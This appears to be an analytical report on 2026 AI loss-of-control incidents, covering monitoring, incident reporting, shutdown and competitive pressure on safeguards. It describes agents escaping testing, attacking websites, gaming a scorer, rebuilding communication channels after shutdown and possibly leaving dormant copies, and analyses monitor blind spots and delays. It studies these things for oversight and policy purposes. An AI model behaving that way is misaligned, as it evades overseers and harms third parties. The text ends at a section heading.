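An escape is a nuisance if people can still switch off the machines the system runs on and the victims can restore what they lost. The known cases of 2026 met both conditions, although luck or one alert person helped some victims.

A single escape can become a disaster even if the system is shut down within minutes, provided it has access to something that many people depend on and have no fallback for. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed millions of computers, though nobody intended harm. An agent that could send out a malicious update on that scale would not need money, a hiding place or a second copy of itself. The damage would depend mostly on how quickly hospitals, banks and power companies could switch to working without the affected machines.

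A death toll in the millions would probably require harm that spreads by itself. An engineered germ would keep infecting people even after someone shut down the AI system that helped make it, so being able to shut down the system matters only before the germ is released. A person could also cause the same catastrophe by misusing an obedient AI system, without any system escaping.

An escaped AI system would have to meet all four of RAND's conditions to kill everyone, and no known system in 2026 could keep running without people. Permanent control would not require that independence if people continued to keep the system running. But even small yearly risks of losing control would add up. If people had a 1% chance each year of breaking the system's hold, they would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century. However, the system could use that time to strengthen its hold, and people who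 relied on it for food and electricity might be unable to remove it without starving.

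## Can institutions detect and stop a dangerous system in time?

The longer an escaped system runs, the more harm it can do, so people need to respond quickly. Someone has to notice the failure, tell those who can act, stop the system and find out what went wrong. AI companies do most of this. Since July 2026 OpenAI has become much faster at stopping systems on its own computers, but governments still take months to act, and no one can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer.

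### Noticing

Only the company that runs an unreleased model can watch it in real time. Governments have no monitors inside AI companies, and a victim such as Hugging Face sees only an unknown attacker.

OpenAI announced stricter monitoring on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Programs check a model's reasoning and actions as it works, then pass suspicious cases to automated investigators and finally to people. According to CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Announces New Security Safeguards After Internal Model Crosses “Critical” Threshold*, a person should pick up a severe alert within 30 minutes and examine it within another 30. If that person can't show in time that the alert is false, the process has to stop.

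This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It might not have changed the decision on 27 June, because staff had traced that alarm to an authorised test and someone in a hurry could easily have dismissed it as false.

False alarms are a serious problem for any rule of this kind. Suppose a company's models make a million runs a day, ten of them dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 will raise about 1,009 alarms, over 99% of them false. Checking them all, at 30 minutes each, would take 63 people a full day, and they would soon expect alarms to be false. A second program that dismissed 99% of the false alarms and passed on 90% of the real ones would leave about 18 alarms, eight of them real. Staff could examine those properly, but two of the ten dangerous runs would never reach a person.

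Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to what the monitored work needs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A company that monitored everything would therefore use about a sixth of its computing power for monitoring.

OpenAI's monitors for its customers review an agent's actions asynchronously, so the agent may have done something harmful before the review ends, according to *Misalignment monitoring*, the company's guide for software developers. The guide warns that the monitors can miss problems and advises customers to require human approval for important actions. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's escapes, but that their ability to detect a loss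 of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

On 16 November OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release tests, as Mills (2026) reported in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*. These evaluators could catch failures that staff overlook or play down, but many of the 2026 failures happened during training or involved models that OpenAI never meant to release.

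### Telling those who can act

A company that discovers a serious failure may have to report it to a government. The deadlines differ widely.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
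| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois's 2026 bill | 72 hours |

The EU figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, which adds that companies report to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. The code's deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a strict deadline is of little use if the company is slow to notice. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May, but the company did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until about 20 July. A five-day limit for reporting that attack would have run out around 25 July, two months after the first warning.

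The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline. California's Senate Bill 53, as passed in 2025, covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and METR saw no attempt to deceive people, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under this law. The EU code covers the attack more clearly, because it was plainly a cybersecurity breach. But neither rule clearly covers a model that misbehaves without hurting anyone or breaking into anything.

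This is a serious gap, since pilots and airlines helped make aviation safer by reporting incidents that did no harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices that shape a reporting system, including whether to collect near misses as well as actual harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the person reporting can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The American state laws make reporting compulsory but cover only severe cases. A system meant to give early warning would need to collect minor ones too.

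OpenAI has begun publishing incidents that no law requires it to disclose. In September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Employees can propose incidents for publication, and an internal group settles disagreements, according to EconoTimes. However, the company still decides which of its own failures the public hears about.

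California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) reports the further claim that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of these incidents. If both figures are right, the public knew of about a third of them. No court has yet tested the allegations, and many of the incidents could have been trivial.

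Even the victims of a breach by an AI system can learn of it late. In June, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. If it had, three months would have been plenty of time for someone to misuse them.

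### Stopping the system

A company can stop a model on its own computers without asking anyone. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's system for doing this, which tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The system also cuts off the output if Control Room itself breaks down. This is safer in an emergency, but an ordinary fault could interrupt a lot of harmless work.

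The 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided to act. The attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of what the rest of the delay costs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents carried out about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. At that pace, they would have managed the following number of actions during each delay:

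| Response | Delay | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on 19 July, from alarm to first shutdowns | 5 hours 34 minutes | 1,630 |
| OpenAI on 20 September, from alarm to manual stop | About 2 hours 33 minutes | 750 |
| OpenAI's August rule, from alert to compulsory stop | Up to 1 hour | 290 |
| Control Room, from order to halt | Up to 35 seconds | 3 |

These are averages, and a single action can do great damage, but they show that a faster switch would now help little. If staff use the full hour the August rule allows, the switch accounts for only 1% of the delay after an alert.

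In September, OpenAI's new safeguards partly failed. TechSpot reports that a monitor detected the research model's internet access within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Detection was much faster than in the spring, when weeks passed between the first sightings and a full understanding. The failure to stop the model is harder to excuse, because a person already knew about the internet access. OpenAI described Control Room publicly only after this incident, and there is no public record yet of how it performs in a real emergency.

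Halting a model's output also does not undo what the model has already done. Ordinary programs an agent has started on other people's computers will keep running, and stolen passwords will still work until their owners change them.

Governments have strong powers over AI companies, but these powers are slow to use. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

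Whether the Act covers the escapes is in dispute. Some lawyers argue that the escapes fall under its research exemption, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and most of the activity in July came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that a test stops being ordinary research once its agents attack real companies. OpenAI could reply that the phrase refers to planned trials, and that it had tried to keep the agents off the internet.

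OpenAI accepts in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its legal duties sometimes apply to models it uses only internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. How far those duties extend is still open to argument. If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, the Act is weakest during training and testing, when most of the known escapes happened.

The Commission has not yet opened a formal case. Its AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic by October and was still assessing their replies on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could begin in December, though the decision may slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). By then, at least five months will have passed since the attack on Hugging Face. At the pace METR measured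 in November, the tasks that leading models can complete would become about two and a half times as long over five months.

American authorities have been no quicker. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack, under general laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, and is asking a court to order better safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in summer 2026, might give federal officials a more direct power. According to CPO Magazine, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model that was out of control and posed a serious threat, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing.

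Such an order would be useful against a company that refused to act. It would have done little in July, when OpenAI was willing to stop its agents but didn't know what they were doing. Legal penalties mainly give companies a reason to prepare before the next failure, so a delay of several months matters less.

### Investigating

Three people carried out the main outside investigation of the July attack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026): Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They had six days on site, and OpenAI set the scope. Three people, each reading one message a minute for eight hours a day, would have needed about 49 days to read the agents' 70,000 messages and files. That workload helps explain why the investigators analysed the records partly with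 an OpenAI model, even though the same model had taken part in the attack.

METR has proposed a more thorough process, in which, according to The Decoder, AI companies would log every case of agents clearly acting against people's intentions. Independent researchers would lead or review deep investigations of the worst cases. The investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents colluded or deceived anyone, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned remedy would remove it.

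To answer these questions, outsiders would have to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. In some cases they might ask for a new model trained without part of the data, to see whether the bad behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a quicker preliminary report giving the public the basic facts.

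METR's case for this is strong. A company that fixes only the flaw its agents used leaves in place whatever made them look for flaws, and OpenAI has already found that its training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. The frequency of these incidents also supports METR's case. Its *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents from several leading developers acted against their users' intentions, all before the summer's attacks became public.

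The main objections to such investigations are practical. An investigator with access to training data and unreleased models would see a company's most valuable secrets, and a long inquiry might end after the company had replaced the model. Neither objection rules out investigations, because confidentiality agreements can protect secrets and the findings would still be useful if the next model was trained similarly.

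OpenAI has accepted part of the principle. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, includes investigations of misalignment among its guidelines for continuing to train an advanced model. OpenAI also supports two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. But AI has no equivalent of the aviation treaty that makes governments responsible for investigating accidents. A company can still decide whom to invite, how long they stay and what they can look at.

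Outside investigators also depend on employees being willing to talk. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling who receives its secrets, but employees who are unsure what they may say will tend to say too little. Rules stating in advance what employees may tell an approved investigator would protect both sides.

### When one company cannot stop it

All the known cases of 2026 ended without anyone shutting down a national network. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University tries to plan for worse cases. He sorts emergencies into three classes by how much infrastructure people would have to restrict or shut down to stop them. He also separates accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control.

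| Class | Disruption that the emergency justifies | Response to an accident | Response to a system that resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic shutdown, limits on speed, compulsory human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on networks or computing | Regulators order shutdowns and divide national networks into separate parts | Governments cut networks, deny the system computing power and coordinate abroad |
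| 2 | Widespread shutdown of essential infrastructure | Several countries shut systems down together | Governments cut off power and production, accepting catastrophic side effects |

In an accident, an automatic circuit-breaker can separate the systems, and people can reconnect them once they understand what happened. Against a system that resists, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that lifting it was safe.

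Gruetzemacher's most useful point is that halting an AI system may not remove the threat, because the system could leave dormant copies that start again when people restore the network. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in July, when its agents found a new way to communicate soon after the company rebuilt the service they were using. Gruetzemacher discusses RAND researcher Michael Vermeer's idea of using defensive AI to hunt down the remaining copies, but nobody has shown that it would work. The surest remedy would be to replace the affected computers and networks, at enormous cost.

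The July case also shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of emergency apart. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, not to escape human control, yet they kept finding ways around obstacles. Officials who treated such a case as an accident might reconnect everything too soon.

The hardest decision would be whether to order a Class 2 shutdown. Suppose that cutting off power across several countries would kill ten million people and that an uncontrolled AI system would otherwise kill all eight billion. If the shutdown were certain to work, it would save lives on average whenever the threat had more than a one in 800 chance of being real. If the shutdown had only a one in ten chance of working, the threshold would be one in 80. But officials who acted on every warning with a one in 80 chance of being real would shut off the power about 80 times for each real threat.

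Gruetzemacher therefore asks for extremely confident verification before a Class 2 shutdown. But he leaves detection and verification outside his framework and argues that a response should work even when both are poor. These aims conflict, because officials with poor detection would seldom be that confident. The framework also has few steps between closing one data centre and disrupting a whole network. He acknowledges this gap but thinks an emergency too big for one data centre would probably involve many.

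His advice on preparation is easier to accept. Stocks of food and medicine, spare power equipment and switches that only a person can operate would all reduce the harm from a shutdown. Officials would then be more willing to order one in time, and an AI system considering a takeover would be less sure of success. The same preparations would help in a storm or a war, even if no such AI system ever appeared.

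### Copies that nobody can recall

Most of these defences depend on a company controlling the machines, so they do not work on an open-weight model that someone runs at home. The European Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model from the market, but the order would not reach copies that people had already downloaded. Only investigation becomes easier, because anyone can run and study the model without permission.

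Governments could still try to deny such a model computing power. A large group of copies needs many expensive servers, and cloud companies can close a customer's account. Gruetzemacher warns that this approach works only if the system depends on computers the authorities can reach. A system that had spread across personal devices, or ran in a country unwilling to help, would be much harder to stop.

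The best protection may be the delay before open-weight models catch up with the leading closed ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026). Bengio and colleagues estimated a gap of less than a year. During that time, defenders can learn what the leading closed models can do and prepare for anyone being able to download a model that can do the same.

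Software makers can use the delay particularly well, because a closed model that finds security flaws can help them repair those flaws before a comparable open model arrives. How much this helps depends on how quickly people install the repairs. If the number of vulnerable computers halves every month, 12.5% are still vulnerable after three months and under 2% after six. If it halves every three months, 50% are still vulnerable after three months and 25% after six. Hospitals and factories with old equipment are likely to be slow to install repairs, and newer models will keep finding new flaws.

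In a few months, a bank could also rehearse working without its main computers, or a company that makes DNA to order could tighten its checks on customers. But a few months is too short for most defences against an engineered germ. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast, and defenders preparing for an attack would not know which germ to expect.

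Theft removes the delay, because the thief gets the leading model itself. A thief who wants an advantage has reason to keep the model secret, so fewer people would probably have it than if the developer had published it. But the thief might be a government with its own data centres, which no other country could switch off without risking a war. The developer may not know about the theft. If it finds out, the EU code gives it five days to report the loss, while Senate Bill 53 covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A warning would let defenders start repairs at once, though the thief could already be using the model.

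## Does competition wear safeguards down?

The AI companies that do most of the work of detecting and stopping dangerous systems also compete with one another. A company that takes longer to make a system safe may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. Competition has already weakened at least one important promise. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, and gave its rivals' likely conduct as the reason. It is harder to show that competition has made the systems themselves less safe.

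### A race that punishes caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe the problem with a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

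A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's hostility towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are fully hostile (e = 1), µ = 1, and neither team knows its own ability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 51%, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises to 0.51 × 0.99, or about 50.5%. The other team has the same reason to cut its safety, and the cuts continue until both reach 0.5. At that point, a further cut of 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.01, but half of those extra wins would end in disaster, so its chance of a safe win would rise by only 0.01 × 0.5, or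 0.005. The cut would also make disaster 0.01 more likely in the half of races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of a safe win by 0.5 × 0.01, the same amount.

Neither team can now gain by changing its safety alone, a situation that economists call a Nash equilibrium. Half of all races end in disaster, and each team's chance of a safe success has fallen from 50% to 25%. Both are worse off than if they had stayed careful. For n teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, the general formula is

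safety = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If the teams know one another's abilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A fully hostile runner-up that is 0.3 behind will overtake a leader whose safety is above 0.3, because it can win with fewer precautions and still have some chance of success. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so the leader's safety averages one third and the risk of disaster is 67%. The formulas give these risks for µ = 1:

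| Teams | Hostility | Teams know nobody's ability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, less hostility between teams always lowers the risk, and the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. More teams usually raise the risk, except when each team knows only its own ability and skill matters much more than skimping on safety. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with µ = 5 and hostility of 0.5, raising the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

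The result about information concerns only what teams know about ability, so it is not an argument for secrecy about safety. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. They suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

The risk in the race model depends heavily on µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. If µ is 2 instead of 1, the risk for two fully hostile teams that know each other's abilities falls from 67% to 42%. Nobody has measured µ for AI companies, and it probably differs between safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring, which takes about 20% extra computing power, is a modest handicap for a company with a clear lead. A pause of several months is a far larger one. The race model therefore suggests that competing companies will keep the safeguards that barely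 slow them down and give up the ones that slow them down most.

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The race model assumes one race, one winner and one choice of safety level, whereas real companies release several AI models a year and can lose customers after a minor failure. The race model also treats safety only as a disadvantage.

### Trading safety for power

Cappelen and colleagues think safety would be unstable even without a race. They expect that researchers who had a fairly powerful and perfectly safe AI system would keep making it more powerful for as long as it stayed safe, with no guarantee that it would. They also suspect that control and power conflict, so that giving up a little control over a perfectly controlled system would allow a lot more power. In the long run, they argue, developers would be unable to resist doing so. They add that this has already happened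 many times, as developers who had AI systems with practically no chance of doing serious harm went on to build riskier ones.

This is a good argument against expecting perfect safety to last, but it does not show that safety will keep falling, because each further cut to safety earns the developer less. Imagine that the first percentage point of risk brings in 20% more revenue, the second 10%, the third 5%, halving each time. A developer that bears all the harm and would give up 8% of its revenue to avoid one point of risk accepts two points and then stops. If it bears only a tenth of the harm, it would give up 0.8%, so it accepts five points. The developer stops adding risk in both cases, but at a higher level when other people bear most of the harm.

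New technology can change where safety levels settle under competition by creating new tradeoffs, but the change isn't necessarily for the worse. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely under strict regulators, and their safety record has kept improving.

If Cappelen and colleagues are right, ending the race between AI companies would not be enough to preserve safeguards. A company with no rivals would have more time to be careful, but it would still be tempted to give up some control over its AI systems in exchange for power.

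### What the companies promised

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic wrote in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

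Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally", and attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

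Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both of which involve AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **Every competitor with such a model is careful.** Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

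Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is close behind. In the race model, when teams know one another's abilities, the leader is as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead closely resembles this result.

OpenAI had already made its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, partly conditional on rivals in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI's clause lets it relax a standing rule when a rival is careless, while Anthropic has no firm duty to delay unless it is ahead or all its close rivals are careful.

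Most other changes to Anthropic's policy had nothing to do with rivals, at least by its own account. The changelog in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records changes in both directions:

| Date | Change | Effect | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments after six months of improvements to a model, not three | Weaker | Frequent assessments left too little time for better ones |
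| October 2024 | New threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research | Stronger | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risks |
| May 2025 | Required security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Weaker | Few employees could do it, and the main threats do not depend on theft |
| February 2026 | Conditional promises to delay replace the general promise to pause | Weaker | A collective action problem |
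| February 2026 | Public risk reports every three to six months | Stronger | More accountability |
| April 2026 | The company's oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger | None |
| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all cleared staff | Weaker | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it might pause in situations other than the two it had listed. This restored some of the earlier caution but did not restore the obligation to pause. The July version was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

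### Competition or experience

The February change is the clearest case of competition weakening a safeguard, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one of the company's executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

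But Anthropic has reasons to blame its rivals for the broken promise. Doing so is more flattering than admitting that the promise had become expensive, and it supports Anthropic's case for regulating every company. And according to the policy, the situation Anthropic fears, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore responding to competition it expected rather than to a loss it had already suffered by being careful.

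Experience also played a part. Anthropic says in the same document that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid", and that it now prefers to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe. The change may be a sensible lesson from two years of practice, but it also gives the company more room to reach the answer it wants, since Anthropic concedes that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

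The original promise was also less firm than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The account grants that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes more bluntly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he prefers doing so openly to doing so silently.

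If competition were the main reason commitments weakened, companies would mostly relax the rules that slow them down. Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. It weakened its promise to pause and its security requirements and made assessments less frequent, all of which save time or money, while it strengthened reporting and outside review, which delay a model much less. However, the most burdensome rules are also the ones a company is most likely to find unworkable, so Anthropic could have relaxed them because of experience rather than competition. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without rivals, and one company's policy is a very small sample.

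Written promises are also an imperfect measure of what a company does. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do the same. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October, nearly three months early. A safeguard therefore improved under a policy with weaker promises. By contrast, the attack on Hugging Face began in tests that OpenAI had not connected to its monitors. It is not known whether haste caused that omission.

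### Customers, staff and courts

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers, but accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real".

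Amodei's view has some independent support. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, although no law required the first of them to. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival that finds a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. But Amodei's main evidence is his own account of recruitment, and he runs the company that benefits from that account. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a race to the top does little good if even the best company's safety standards are far too low.

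Customers reward some kinds of safety more than others. A bank has an obvious reason to avoid an agent that might delete its database, but much less reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to attack a stranger. Mowshowitz believes AI companies invest too little in alignment even for their own good, and would sell more if they did more work on it. If he is right, some of the neglect is bad judgement, and companies that persist in it should eventually lose customers to competitors that invest more.

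Liability gives companies a reason to avoid harming strangers, because victims can sue. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every AI regulation. But he thinks liability alone is not enough, and Mowshowitz agrees. A company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Liability therefore works much better for limited harm than for a catastrophe, and no one could sue after human extinction.

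Insurance could discourage carelessness before anything goes wrong, because insurers can charge riskier companies more. But to set prices, insurers need some idea of how often catastrophes occur, and there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Insurers can also go bankrupt, just as AI companies can.

### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories warn that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They write that society may need to buy time, but that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

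They want the United States government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools would let governments and companies slow the whole field together if they decided to.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By one early count, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. They include many senior people who see the pressure firsthand.

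The letter is good evidence that insiders feel competitive pressure, but weaker evidence of how that pressure has affected safeguards. It also partly served the companies' interests. OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and asking for government action shifts some responsibility away from those who build the systems. Nate Soares complained that the letter understated the danger. Mowshowitz replied that getting so many signatures required a vaguer text.

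Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but any company that slows alone risks losing. The two-team race has the same structure, and it shows why a legal minimum could help. If a law forces both teams to keep their safety at 0.8 or above, each would still like to undercut the other but can't, so both choose 0.8. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to 20%, and each team's chance of a safe success rises from 25% to 40%. A company could therefore sincerely support a law that requires precautions it would not take alone. An agreement among the companies is harder, partly because laws against collusion might forbid it, as one signatory from OpenAI noted.

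Existing rules only partly stop companies from undercutting each other on safety. According to GovAI, the companies' own frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so some voluntary practices are becoming legal duties. But California's law mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer can still lower its standard by publishing a weaker one. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, so it cannot stop a company from undercutting the others.

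A national law also doesn't bind foreign rivals. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. Amodei shares some of this concern, and wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while continuing to restrict exports. At home, he proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI may improve itself.

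However, companies can slow down on their own to some extent. OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026. In November, nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

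This is evidence against the strongest claims about competitive pressure, but six weeks is a short delay. At the pace METR measured in November, a rival that kept going for six weeks would have models that could handle tasks about 30% longer. No leading company has yet shown that it would accept a delay of a year while its rivals continued.

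## Do small failures make a catastrophe less likely?

An accident might persuade companies and governments to slow down when arguments have not, so a small failure now could prevent a much larger one later. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, goes further and argues that safety measures can do harm, because they postpone the first serious failure until AI is more powerful. The paper presents this as a puzzle, since the conclusion seems absurd but it is hard to say which premise is false.

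### The doomed climber

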